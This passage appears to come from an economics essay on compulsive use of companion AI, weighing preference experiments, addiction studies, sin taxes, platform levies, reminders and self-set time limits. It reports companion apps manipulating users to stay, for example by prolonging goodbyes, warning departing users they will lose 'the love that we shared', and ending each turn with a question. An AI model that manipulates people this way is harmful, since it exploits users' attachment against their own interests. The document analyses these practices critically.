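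Finally, the researchers would offer some people the chance to change their settings late at night, in the middle of a conversation. A person who pays $3 in the morning to stop the messages and turns them back on at midnight has shown both parts of compulsive use. The researchers would also need to measure how much time each feature added, because a feature that people dislike in advance but that does not keep them talking is annoying rather than compulsive.

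Each of the three features raises its own difficulties:

- **Unprompted messages** are the easiest to test, because the researchers can switch them off without changing the companion's character. They also reach people who had been doing something else, which makes them a plausible trigger for unwanted use. Ruth might still be glad of a "good morning".
- **Memory** is useful, since nobody wants to explain every evening who their sister is. Established users might pay a lot to keep a shared history they would not have chosen to build, so the experiment should include new users too.
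- **Simulated affection** is the hardest to remove, because for many users it is the product. Eom and colleagues recall the grief of Replika users when the company withdrew erotic role-play in 2023. Researchers could avoid doing the same by testing affection in a new character. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week, and from the third week their perceptions of it moved closer to how they saw their own companions.

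The results might not justify a ban even if most people dislike a feature. Suppose 60% of users would pay $2 to stop unprompted messages and 40% would pay $4 to keep them. Removing the messages for everyone would leave users 40 cents worse off on average, whereas an on/off setting would suit both groups.

However, people can only judge features they understand, and a chatbot that has learned to prolong goodbyes has no setting labelled "prolong goodbyes". Other cases are easier to judge. Character.AI warned people deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared", a message that few users would probably ask in advance to receive.

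### What people who call themselves addicted describe

That warning comes from *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 334 Reddit posts and comments about people's own addictive use of chatbots. The researchers classed 125 as what they call escapist roleplay, in which people become absorbed in stories they create with the bot. In another 86, people were attached to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner. A further 13 described asking question after question until it interfered with their lives, and the rest did not clearly fit a type.

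Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described the chatbot dominating the person's thoughts, 32% conflict with other parts of life, 23% an inability to cut down and 19% distress without it. The figure for inability to cut down is low for people who consider themselves addicted, but people posting on Reddit weren't asked about each symptom and may have left out some they had.

The researchers found that people opened more conversations at once or began relying on chatbots for more parts of their lives. They did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time, so a measure based on rising hours could miss this change.

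The types may also need different kinds of help. All four people with companion-type problems who tried spending more time with others found it useful, but none of the three role-players who tried it did. People found hobbies or substitutes for roleplay, such as writing stories, helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about them. The numbers are tiny, but they would make sense if some people miss having company while others miss the stories.

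*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 8,207 interactions with companions from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities, and sorted the interactions by the role the companion played. Companions acting as coaches had one of the highest rates of disruption to daily life, at 25% of interactions, compared with 17% for friends. This may be because people look for a coach when their lives are already going badly.

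Neither of these studies can show how common addiction is. Shen and colleagues searched for people discussing addiction and kept only those who said they had it. People who use a companion happily without thinking about it, or who quit long ago, have little reason to post in such forums. The researchers also could not verify the posts, which came from English-language communities. In a sample checked by human annotators, the language model in the larger study classified signs of addiction correctly about 80% of the time.

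### Is attachment being mistaken for addiction?

A more basic problem is that researchers can define the signs of addiction so broadly that they include ordinary attachment. One Reddit user sent a picture of a burrito to an AI boyfriend and was left blushing and "completely distracted at work". Agarwal and colleagues count this as two signs of addiction, salience and a change of mood. By that standard, most people in the first month of a love affair would show signs of addiction too. The researchers also relabelled the tolerance component of Griffiths' addiction model as "attachment to chatbot", which makes attachment itself a symptom.

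Several people Eom and colleagues interviewed objected to being treated as ill. One, who had healthy relationships with other people, resented the assumption that companion users cannot get along with anyone. Another disliked being seen as someone who needed rescuing. A third felt stigmatised when ChatGPT changed its tone and put the conversation into a safety mode. Mislabelling therefore does harm, and it may also discourage people who do have a problem from talking about it.

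This objection rules out some of the evidence but not all of it. One interviewee described a change of model as having a companion "ripped out of my arms", which shows how much the companion mattered but not whether the person would have chosen to use it less. The definitions listed by Hwang and colleagues reflect this distinction. Attachment forms when a person finds a partner safe and reliable, while salience, tolerance and withdrawal describe the hold an activity has on a person.

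Attachment and compulsion can also occur together. Another interviewee, who missed the warmth of an older ChatGPT model, said of their emotional dependence, "I am not blind. I see that I am." Others considered their companions both valuable and addictive. To find out whether such people have a self-control problem, a researcher has to ask what they would change and whether they have managed to change it, rather than infer the answer from how much they love the companion.

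### What if the companion changes what people want?

Asking users what they would choose assumes that their preferences are a fair standard, but a companion may change those preferences. Suppose Ruth enjoyed her bridge club before she fell ill, recovers after two years, and now prefers her companion to going back. She is satisfied with this, though she would have been appalled two years ago. It is unclear whether a regulator should go by her earlier preferences or her current ones.

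There is some evidence that using a companion AI can change how people understand it. In the British trial, people who used the friendlier versions came to see the chatbot as more of a friend and less of a tool than people who used the distant versions did. Kirk and colleagues also found that four weeks of use shifted participants' beliefs about whether AI is conscious. If use does change people's understanding in this way, approval from long-term users is partly a result of the product itself.

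But most good things change people too. Someone who learns the cello comes to love music they once found dull, and few parents would trust their childless younger selves to judge what a child is worth. A user's earlier self has not been influenced by the companion, but also has no experience of it.

Using a companion AI can change how much people want to use it, so one response is to ask them whether they want less use both before they start and after a year. If the answers match, the change in preferences does not matter. If they differ, facts about the person's life help, since harms such as lost sleep are bad for them whichever preferences they have. A long break may also help, because people can then compare life with and without the companion at some distance from the habit.

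It also matters whether people took the change into account when they began. Becker and Murphy's rational addict does, but the social media users mostly did not, so their early choices were not informed consent to what they came to want. When a person's earlier and later selves disagree, and neither was mistaken about the facts, no test can settle which is right.

### Who decides what is good for Adam?

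Some economists think the search for people's real interests is misguided. Robert Sugden argues in *The Community of Advantage* (2018) that economists who want to correct mistakes imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that human psychology distorts. He sees no reason to believe in this agent. A customer may want cake more when it is at the front of the counter, and better reasoning would not reveal how much they truly want it, because reasoning does not determine what people like. Sugden would judge policies by whether they give people more opportunities to get whatever they might want.

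Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman make a related objection in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). If Adam says at noon that he wants to sleep at midnight, but at midnight he wants to talk, the conflict does not show which preference is the mistake. He may be too strict at noon because he is not lonely then. They add that regulators rarely know how large a bias is, how it varies between people, or what people already do to manage it. A cap designed for Adam could harm Ruth, and it could be useless to Adam if he has already found a way to cope.

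Douglas Bernheim and Dmitry Taubinsky defend a more limited correction in *Behavioral Public Economics* (2018). They take people's own judgements as the standard, without needing to assume a hidden rational self, and would set a choice aside only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options or their consequences. If someone keeps paying for a companion because they wrongly believe it has cured their loneliness, that choice is a poor guide to their interests. When the remaining choices conflict, the economist reports a range.

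Adam knows at midnight that he will be tired, so on this approach both of his judgements may count. Suppose that at noon he thinks the hour after midnight leaves him $3 worse off, and at midnight he thinks it leaves him $1 better off. The estimate should then be a range, from a loss of $3 to a gain of $1. Allcott and colleagues chose to treat the advance judgement as the correct standard when they estimated overuse; their experiment did not measure whether it is.

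These arguments count most against rules that Adam and Ruth cannot opt out of. A lock that Adam could choose to put on his own app would not affect Ruth, and no regulator would need to know how long either of them should talk. The lock would still restrict Adam at midnight, however, and on Sugden's view his wish to talk then is as much his own as his earlier decision to set the lock.

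## Would a tax on companion AI correct the problem?

In theory, a tax can correct an internality as it corrects pollution, by raising the price to reflect harm that buyers ignore. But people who use a companion for free or for a flat monthly fee pay no hourly price that a tax could raise. A government could instead tax the company to make long conversations less profitable, though some such taxes would reward companies for changes that don't help users.

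### The right tax for one person

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2006), in *Optimal sin taxes*, worked out such taxes for fatty foods and other things that people consume too much of by their own reckoning. A simpler version appears in O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, where a person decides each week whether to buy a bag of crisps. The bag costs p, gives pleasure worth v, and does later damage to health worth c. Someone who counted everything would buy it when v is more than c + p. A person with a self-control problem multiplies the costs by β, which is below one, and so buys whenever v is more than β(c + p). A tax of t raises that threshold to β(c + p + t), and the person buys only when they should if:

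t = ((1 − β)/β)(c + p)

If the bag costs $1, the damage is $2 and β is 0.9, the right tax is 33 cents. The buyer then compares the pleasure with 0.9 × $3.33, or $3, the true cost.

The calculation is even simpler in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's model of social media, where temptation adds γ dollars to the appeal of each hour. A tax of γ dollars an hour cancels that added appeal, so people use the app for as long as they would have chosen in advance.

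### One rate for different people

A government cannot see each person's γ and would have to charge everyone the same. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, derive the best single rate. If nobody else is harmed, and the government values a dollar equally whoever holds it, the rate is:

t = Σγᵢrᵢ / Σrᵢ

Here γᵢ is person i's marginal internality, meaning the ignored cost to them of one more hour, and rᵢ is how much they cut their use when the price rises by a dollar. The best tax is therefore the average marginal internality, with more weight on people who respond more to price.

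Suppose Ruth and Adam each talk to a companion for three hours a day. Adam ignores a cost of $3 an hour at the margin, Ruth ignores none, and a charge of $1 an hour would cut either's use by 40 minutes a day. Because they respond equally, the best tax is the average of the costs they ignore, $1.50 an hour, and each of them cuts down to two hours. Adam gains $2.25 a day because the hour he gives up was worth that much less to him than it cost, while Ruth loses 75 cents because hers was worth that much more. These figures assume the government returns the $3 a day that each pays in tax.

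A small tax has a much better ratio of gain to loss. At 10 cents an hour, Adam and Ruth would each give up four minutes a day. Adam would gain about 20 cents and Ruth would lose a third of a cent, because she barely valued those minutes. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that in their model some tax beats no tax whatever the mix of people, provided the government returns the money. The best rate can be larger. It is about 15% of the price if half of buyers have a β of 0.9, the rest have perfect self-control, and the health damage is twice the price.

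### When compulsive users respond least

Now suppose that Adam hardly thinks about money at midnight, so a charge of $1 an hour cuts his use by only 10 minutes a day, while Ruth, who lives on a pension, still cuts hers by 40. He still ignores a cost of $3 an hour at the margin. The best tax falls from $1.50 to:

(3 × 10 + 0 × 40)/50 = $0.60

At that rate, Adam gives up six minutes a day and Ruth gives up 24. He gains 27 cents and she loses 12, so the net benefit is a tenth of what it was when they responded equally. A government that overlooked this difference in response and charged $1.50 would do more harm than good, because Ruth would lose 75 cents a day and Adam would gain only 56.

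There is some evidence that people with poor self-control respond less to sin taxes. In *Sin Taxes and Self-Control*, Schmacker and Smed (2020) studied Danish households as a soft-drink tax rose in 2012 and was repealed in 2014, and as a fat tax was introduced in 2011 and repealed in 2013. When the taxes rose, people with low self-control cut their purchases less than people with high self-control. When the taxes fell, both groups increased their purchases by similar amounts. Schmacker and Smed attribute the difference partly to habit, and conclude that prices are not an effective tool for targeting self-control problems.

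Theory alone cannot settle whether a tax would correct the problem. In the model of *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (2009), the best tax is higher than the average distortion from self-control problems. The formula gives this result if the people with the worst self-control respond most to the tax. Nobody appears to have measured how companion users respond to an hourly price. If cues often trigger their use, as in Bernheim and Rangel's account of addiction, the heaviest users may respond very little.

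### How large would the tax be?

The social media experiment gives a rough idea of the size. Allcott and colleagues report that self-control problems cost the average person $4.62 over three weeks and add 48 minutes of use a day. Over 21 days, that is 16.8 hours of overuse. If demand is a straight line, the last hour of overuse costs twice as much as the average one, so the tax should be:

2 × $4.62/16.8 = $0.55 an hour

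But this is only half of $1.09, the researchers' main estimate of γ. The two figures differ because the $4.62 covers only the 24.3 minutes of daily overuse without habit formation, not the 48 minutes. Those 24.3 minutes come to 8.5 hours over three weeks, and 2 × $4.62/8.5 is $1.09. The better figure for the tax is therefore $1.09 an hour, or up to about $3 by the researchers' other methods.

Habit formation affects how much the tax reduces use more than it affects the rate. In the model, a charge of $1.09 would cut use by 24 minutes a day at first and by 48 minutes once habits had weakened. The rate should be higher than $1.09 if the habit itself does harm that people ignore, and lower if it does them good. The experiment could not measure that effect.

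Once habits had adjusted, the average participant would use the apps for about an hour and three-quarters a day and would also pay $1.91 a day in tax, or $57 a month. The same researchers estimate that the overuse the tax is meant to prevent costs that person about 22 cents a day. Even if the true cost were several times higher, the tax would leave most users worse off than the overuse does, unless the revenue was returned to them.

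None of these amounts applies directly to companion AI, where temptation and habit could each be stronger or weaker than on social media. The estimate of γ also reflects how the apps worked in 2020. If a tax led companies to change their products, temptation would change, and so would the right tax.

### A subscription has no price per hour

Suppose Ruth and Adam each pay $10 a month for unlimited conversation, and the government adds a 20% sales tax. They now pay $12, but another hour of conversation still costs them nothing, so the tax affects only the decision to subscribe. People who valued the companion at between $10 and $12 a month will cancel, and many of them will be light users with no problem to correct. Adam, who has deleted the app four times and come back, will probably keep subscribing.

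An ordinary sales tax works better on extras priced separately, such as images or additional messages. A customer who expects to buy five images a month but buys thirty would pay the tax on each of the thirty at the time of purchase.

O'Donoghue and Rabin propose a cleverer scheme called a sin licence. The government sets a high tax but sells a cheap exemption that people must buy in advance. In the simplest case, where everyone knows what they will want later, a licence costing one cent is enough. People who think in a calm moment that they should consume will buy it, and the high tax will deter the rest.

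A licence for a companion would have to cover a set number of hours. If it covered unlimited use, Adam would buy one for his first hour and then have no protection from the next two. With a limited licence, he could buy an hour a day and Ruth could buy three. New users and people who forgot to buy a licence would face the full tax, so the government could not set it too high. People who bought a licence on an unusually lonely evening might also buy too many hours, because they would overestimate how much company they would want later.

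### Who pays, and what the company would change

In most markets it makes little difference whether the buyer or the seller pays a tax to the government, because the price adjusts. It matters more when the service is free. A company that owes 50 cents in tax for each hour of conversation can still charge users nothing. Users then have no new reason to stop, but the company has a reason not to prolong their conversations.

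| Tax | Who hands it over | What it rewards the company for |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per minute | Users | Making each minute worth more, or the charge easy to forget |
| Levy on long hours | The company | Ending conversations sooner, or encouraging short, frequent ones |
| Revenue tax | The company | Making replies cheaper to produce |
| Advertising tax | The company | Showing fewer adverts, or charging a fee instead |

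A charge per minute comes closest to the theory. At $1.09 an hour, it would be just under two cents a minute, and users could watch the total rise. But everyone who uses a free app would have to provide payment details, and users would see the charge increasing even while they talked about a bereavement. Taxes on communication can also be used to suppress criticism, which was the main purpose of Uganda's 2018 tax on social media users, according to *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (Belgroun, Michel and Gandon, 2025).

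### A levy on long hours

Carnovale and Ramirez (2022), in *Online Platforms & Mental Health*, argue that the main problem with games and social media is that companies induce people to overuse them. They propose a payment by the company for each user who spends too long. As Belgroun and colleagues set it out, the total levy is:

T = Σt(xᵢ)

where t(xᵢ) = 0 if xᵢ < x̄, and t(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ − x̄) if xᵢ ≥ x̄

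Here xᵢ is the time that user i spends, x̄ is an agreed threshold, and f sets the payment for time above it. Because the harm is hard to value, Carnovale and Ramirez would base f on what the company earns from extra time. If another hour of conversation brings in four cents of advertising revenue, a four-cent levy makes the company indifferent to whether the user stays. The company might then stop sending notifications to someone close to the threshold.

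This levy would be much smaller than the tax in the theory, which is an advantage for anyone who values free services. Character.AI's projected revenue was about $2.50 per user per year. At $1.09 per hour, the tax on each user would have exceeded that revenue in less than two and a half hours, and the company would have had to charge by the hour or shut down. A levy of a few cents would not reduce Adam's existing temptation, but it would remove the company's reward for adding to it.

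The rule works less well for subscriptions. Under a flat fee, another hour of use brings in no immediate revenue, so a levy based on that revenue would be zero, even if long conversations made people more likely to renew. A regulator could try to estimate the value of those renewals. But a company can also increase attachment without long conversations, as Chai did, and a levy on time would encourage more of this.

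The levy also treats Ruth like Adam. With a threshold of an hour a day, the company would owe the same amount for each, and might make its app dull for both after the first hour. It could avoid some of the levy by splitting its characters between several apps, each with its own one-hour threshold. Carnovale and Ramirez point out that people might still use the apps less, because moving from one to another is a natural moment to stop.

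Belgroun and colleagues suggest adding a charge for notifications above a certain number per user. For companions, this looks more promising than the charge for time. It would discourage a company from sending Adam six messages in an evening, while Ruth could still have her "good morning" and talk all afternoon.

### Taxing revenue or advertising

A tax on a company's revenue affects long conversations only indirectly. Suppose an hour of conversation brings in six cents and costs five cents in computing. A 20% tax leaves the company with 4.8 cents, so the hour loses money and the company has no reason to prolong it. But if the company switches to a model that costs three cents an hour, the hour is profitable again. The effect is weaker still with subscriptions. Without the tax, a five-cent hour covers its cost if it raises the chance that a user renews a $10 subscription by 0.5 percentage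 points. The tax raises that threshold to only 0.625 points.

A tax on advertising might even increase use. *Multi-Sided Platform Strategy, Taxation, and Regulation* (Benzell and Collis, 2019) models Facebook using more than 40,000 survey responses. Adverts annoy people, so they discourage use much as a price would. In the model, Facebook also values having many users, so when a tax makes adverts less worthwhile, it shows fewer of them and attracts more people. A 3% advertising tax raises consumer surplus by 2%, while a tax of $10 a month for each user lowers it by 3%, because the company extracts more from a smaller group. Stanford HAI (2020) summarises the paper as finding that a tax on advertising would raise Facebook use and a tax on users would reduce it.

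Consumer surplus counts any use that people choose as a benefit to them, so those gains could include more overuse. The model also concerns whether people join, not how long they stay, and it depends on the value that Facebook users get from one another, which is mostly absent for companion users. But the effect of removing adverts would carry over, because a companion that interrupts the conversation less often is more pleasant to talk to and harder to stop using.

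*The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) calls for a tax large enough to make companies abandon advertising as a business model. It proposes taxing a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year at 50% and exempting subscriptions. In their view, selling adverts gives platforms a reason to hold people's attention by any means, often by provoking outrage, whereas a subscription company depends on lasting quality. The economist Paul Romer has proposed a similar tax that starts at $5 billion, mainly to reduce the power of the largest platforms.

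Either tax would miss most companion apps. Character.AI's projected revenue from all sources was a tenth of Acemoglu and Johnson's threshold. A large company that sold adverts in a general assistant could owe the tax, and might switch to charging users a flat fee. It would then have less reason to prolong conversations, but it would still profit from users' attachment.

Advertising can also harm people in ways unrelated to the hours they spend. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which some users take adverts to be more informative than they are. These users buy too much of the advertised products, and their demand raises the price for everyone else. In this model, a tax on digital adverts can improve welfare. If a trusted companion recommended products for money, this harm could be a good reason to tax its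 advertising, separate from overuse.

### Are harms to users externalities?

Belgroun and colleagues make the broadest case for a tax on what they call attention capture. They treat attention as a resource that platforms collect from users and sell to advertisers. The tax would equal the gap between what one more unit of attention costs society and what it costs the platform, at the level of use that is best for society. The costs to society they count include depression, poor sleep and lost autonomy among users, as well as political polarisation, all of which they call negative externalities.

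The harms to users are internalities at most, which affects the size of the tax. A factory that makes its neighbours ill ignores all of the harm, so the tax should cover all of it. People who use an app may already have taken part of the harm to themselves into account. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023), in *Sin Taxes*, stress that the right tax depends on how far people underestimate the harm, not on how large it is. By Gruber and Köszegi's figures for cigarettes, a tax on the whole harm would be about ten times too high for a smoker with a β of 0.9.

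Users deal with the company directly and can leave, so the company already loses business over any harm they notice and mind. A tax is needed for the harm they overlook, and for harm to people who never signed up. One could defend the wording of Belgroun and colleagues on the grounds that the harm falls on users and the company ignores it, but that defence leaves out the business the company already loses.

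Harm to non-users could justify a tax on social media. Brookings' *Product market traps in social media* (2026) describes an experiment in which the average student would have paid to remove TikTok and Instagram from their campus. That argument hardly applies to companions, which people use in private. Most companions also don't fit the market that Belgroun and colleagues describe, because an app funded by subscriptions sells conversation to users rather than attention to advertisers.

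### The burden on poor and isolated people

If poor people consume more of a product, they pay more of the tax. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky extend their formula to a government that values a dollar more when a poor person has it:

t = γ̄(1 + σ) + e + Cov(g, s)/D

Here γ̄ is the weighted average internality and e is the harm to others. σ is positive if the tax corrects more overuse among the poor, either because they make larger mistakes or because they respond more. In the last term, g is the extra weight on poorer people, s is the part of consumption that varies with income because tastes differ, and D is the change in average consumption when the tax rises by a dollar. D is negative, so if poorer people have a stronger taste for the product, the last term reduces the tax. Concern for the poor can therefore raise or lower the tax.

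For sugary drinks in the United States, the two effects partly offset each other. Adults in households with incomes below $10,000 buy about 101 litres a year, twice as much as those in households above $100,000. But the poorest households also overestimate the drinks' benefit by more, about 1.1 cents an ounce compared with 0.8 for the richest. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky estimate that the best national tax is 1.42 cents an ounce, and that the average household at every income level would gain from it.

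They estimated the mistakes by predicting how many sugary drinks people would consume if they knew as much about nutrition as dietitians and had perfect self-control. This method would overstate the mistakes if people who know a lot about nutrition also happen to like sugary drinks less. Evidence from tobacco also supports corrective taxes, though. O'Donoghue and Rabin cite Gruber and Mullainathan's study of Canadian survey data, which found that higher local cigarette taxes led to greater happiness.

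Isolation is a harder problem for the tax than poverty. If Ruth kept talking for three hours a day at $1.09 an hour, she would pay $98 a month in tax. If the government shared the revenue equally among users, and the average user talked for half an hour a day, she would get back about $16. An exemption for housebound people would help her, but she would have to prove that she was housebound to qualify.

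The formula would not reflect Ruth's loss, because it gives people with the same income the same weight, however many friends they have. A government could decide to give isolated people more weight, as it does for the poor. It could also spend the revenue on visits and lunch clubs, which might do more for her than a rebate. But a tax that worked well would still fall most heavily on people with the worst alternatives to a chatbot.

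### Where the hours would go

When a city taxes sugary drinks, some residents buy them outside the city. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky estimate that this could lower the best tax for a city to 0.53 cents an ounce, compared with 1.42 cents for a national tax. Companion users could avoid a tax even more easily, by opening a general assistant instead. If half of the hours that a tax removed from companion apps moved to an assistant with the same internality per hour, each hour removed would do half as much good, and the best tax rate would be half as high.

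Users could easily switch from a taxed companion app to a general assistant, since most people who use AI for company already use one. A per-minute tax on assistants would fall mainly on other tasks. Taxing only emotional conversations would require the company to report them to the tax authority, and could raise the price for someone who mentioned a divorce while asking for help with a spreadsheet.

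People can also run an open model on their own computer, which leaves no company to tax. Not many people would do this to save a few dollars, but a heavy user facing $98 a month might. They would avoid the tax but lose any safeguards. They would also avoid the company's efforts to keep them talking, so switching could reduce overuse for some people.

### Has any government proposed one?

No government appears to have proposed taxing companion AI for its effects on users. Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington passed companion-chatbot laws in 2026, but MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes rules on disclosure, reminders and the protection of children, and mentions no tax. Belgroun and colleagues knew of no country that had taxed companies for capturing attention.

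American politicians have proposed several taxes on AI for other reasons. Osmonbekov (2026) describes a House proposal to tax major AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The rate would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for new jobs. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to tax "systemically important AI activity", according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to amend the Internal Revenue Code of 1986* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Fulton, 2026) reports other ideas, including a tax on the energy that data centres use.

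A tax on tokens would act a little like a charge for time, since longer conversations use more tokens. But an AI agent writing software can use far more tokens in an hour than someone chatting with a companion, so most of the tax would fall on work. The tax would also give companion companies a reason to shorten replies, and users who get shorter replies may stay just as long.

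## Do defaults, reminders and self-set limits help?

A tax high enough to get Adam to bed would leave Ruth with less money or less company. A lighter measure, such as a time limit that users can switch off or a message suggesting a break, might help him and hardly affect her. But many of the measures that companies and legislators have chosen so far are too weak to help Adam much.

### The case for a light touch

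Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) make the best-known argument for such measures in *Regulation for Conservatives*. They favour "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that greatly help people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to everyone else. They hoped to persuade people who distrust regulation, because such a rule does little harm even if mistakes turn out to be rare.

Their test is a simple sum. Suppose a share p of users make a mistake and each gains B from the rule, while everyone else loses C. The rule does more good than harm if:

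pB > (1 − p)C

Camerer and colleagues also count the cost of running the scheme and any change in companies' profits. If one user in ten is like Adam and gains $2 a week from a break prompt, and the rest each bear five cents' worth of annoyance, the average gain across all users is 20 cents and the average loss is 4.5 cents.

This calculation depends on C being small, and it may not be. *Paternalism and Psychology* discusses an argument by two of Camerer's co-authors, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, that soft paternalism puts a "psychic tax" on an activity. A government can return the money from an ordinary tax, but nobody receives anything when a message makes Ruth feel foolish or sad. If that feeling costs her and people like her 50 cents a week, the average loss rises to 45 cents and the rule fails.

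Light measures for companion AI come in four kinds, which suit different people:

| Device | Whom it could help |
|---|---|
| Reminder that the companion is a machine | People who believe, or half believe, that it is a person |
| Break prompt | People who have lost track of time |
| Default limit that users can switch off | People who would like a limit but have never set one |
| Limit that users set themselves | People who know they overuse the companion |

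### Reminders that the companion is not human

Legislators like reminders that a companion is a machine, but most people who seek one out already know this. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper by public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media and technology researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo, who argue that knowing this doesn't stop people becoming attached. It may even make attachment more likely, because people confide in a chatbot that they think won't judge or tease them, and confiding makes them feel closer to it.

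Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also expect reminders to hurt some users. A person who is comforted by a companion but sad that it isn't human will feel that sadness again with every reminder. They warn that in the most extreme cases a reminder could prompt suicidal thoughts, and they mention a young person who died by suicide after writing of a wish to join the chatbot. The message shows that a user can have this wish, but not that a reminder can cause it.

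Labels seem to have some effect on behaviour. PsyPost's *study finds users disclose more to ai chatbots introduced as human* reports that people revealed modestly more to a chatbot introduced as human. This seems to conflict with the claim that people confide in chatbots because they are not human, although both could be true of different people. The result suggests that a notice at the start might make a new user slightly more guarded, but it provides little evidence about how repeated notices affect someone who has talked to the same character for a year.

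No randomised trial appears to have tested the repeated reminders that companion laws require. Their effect may well fade over time. *Safety Nudges* (2026) cites research in which people paid less and less attention to repeated security warnings. Its own trial put risk notices into ChatGPT and Claude, but participants saw them for only about a week, which is too short to show whether people stop reading them.

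Even if people read a reminder that their companion is software, most would learn nothing new. Adam already knows this, but he may overlook how his late nights add up. A reminder that he talked for 21 hours this week, when he had said he wanted to talk for seven, would be more useful.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

Better evidence on default limits comes from a lawsuit. TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for under-18s in March 2023, according to Shepparton News' *TikTok aware of risks to teens, court document alleges*. KEYT reports that teenagers who reach the limit can enter a passcode and carry on.

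Kentucky later sued TikTok, and some of the company's internal findings became public. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that in TikTok's own tests the time-limit tool reduced teenagers' average use by 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Average use was still 47 minutes above the limit.

TikTok may not have wanted a larger fall. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, Kentucky alleges that the company judged the feature by three measures, the first being public trust gained through media coverage. None was time spent. The complaint also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the feature cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. These are one side's allegations, based on documents the state selected, but the 1.5-minute fall is the company's own figure.

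Defaults are much more powerful in pensions, where people who do nothing stay enrolled and keep saving for decades. A teenager who reaches a default limit of sixty minutes on a video app is already watching and wants the next video, and entering the passcode takes a few seconds. Because inertia keeps them watching, a default limit needs to be more than a screen they can dismiss.

The limits in the social media experiment cut adults' use by 16%, more than ten times the percentage reduction on TikTok. The comparison isn't a fair test of defaults, because those adults had volunteered for a study and chosen their own limits, and most couldn't override a limit immediately. But it suggests ways to improve TikTok's limits. Allcott and colleagues propose that governments could require apps to prompt users regularly to consider a limit, or to start everyone with a default limit that they can adjust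 or turn off. They note that most platforms already offer limits but few people use them, partly because companies bury them in settings menus.

For companion AI, asking users to set their own limits may be better than choosing one limit for everyone. An app could ask new users how long they want to talk each day and when they want to stop, and ask again after a month. Ruth could answer "no limit" in a few seconds, so C would stay small. But some people would click past the question. Without the guidance that participants in the social media experiment received, the limits would probably also have less effect than they did there.

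### How hard should a limit be to lift?

People who set their own limits have to choose between commitment and flexibility. If Adam can't lift his limit, it will shut him out on the night his father goes into hospital, and he may delete the tool the next morning. But if he can lift it with one tap, he will probably do so every night.

Both problems occur in practice. *SwitchTube* (Lukoff, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reviewed earlier research and found that stricter tools generally reduce screen time more but also frustrate people into abandoning them. People who can choose how strict a tool is tend to start with difficult settings and drift towards easier ones, and *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) found that they expect to return to the stricter settings soon. They seem to be naive about their self-control even when using a tool meant to support it.

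Delaying extra time is a possible compromise. Phone Dashboard, the app in the social media experiment, warned people five minutes and one minute before they reached a limit, then closed the app they were using. The researchers randomly divided people with limits into five equal groups. Four groups could have as much extra time as they asked for, either immediately or after a wait of two, five or 20 minutes. The fifth could not extend a limit that day. Anyone could give up limits permanently, and about 4% did.

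This is the right experiment for finding out how much friction a limit needs, but its results on that question are not yet out. In June 2026, Allcott and colleagues listed the paper on them, *Flexibility through Delay* (with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer), as in preparation. The published reduction of 22 minutes a day is an average over all five versions, so it can't show whether a two-minute wait works nearly as well as a lock or whether the strict versions account for most of the effect.

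### Why a short delay might be enough

A delay works because people are most tempted by what they can have immediately. If Adam's extra hour starts a few minutes after he asks for it, his choice should be closer to the one he would make at noon.

Suppose that at noon Adam thinks the hour after midnight would leave him $3 worse off. At midnight, temptation adds $4 to its appeal, so he carries on. If the temptation halves for every h minutes that he has to wait, then after a delay of D minutes it is worth:

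4 × (1/2)^(D/h)

He will ask for the extra hour only if this is more than $3. The shortest delay that stops him is therefore h × log₂(4/3), or about 0.42h:

| Temptation halves every | Shortest delay that works |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 25 minutes |

If temptation fades within a few minutes, a two-minute delay is enough, and it barely inconveniences Ruth on a day when she has a good reason to talk for longer. If temptation takes an hour to halve, even the longest delay in the experiment would be too short, and Adam would be annoyed by the 20-minute wait and still stay up.

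The calculation also assumes that Adam makes only one decision a night, but he can ask again at ten past twelve and at half past. He needs to give in only once, so a delay that stops him nine times out of ten may still fail on most nights if he thinks about the companion often enough.

### Does the pull of a companion fade?

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly the temptation to talk to a companion fades. The urge to watch another short video plausibly passes soon after the screen goes dark, because the viewer doesn't know what the next one would have been. The urge to continue a conversation may last longer, because a user who is interrupted knows what they were talking about.

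Companions also give people reasons to come back. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reported that their companions ended every turn with a question, even at natural stopping points. When one participant left for school, his companion said it wanted to hear that night how the day had gone. A pause that begins with an unanswered question may leave the user thinking about the answer. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, curiosity was a large part of why people kept talking.

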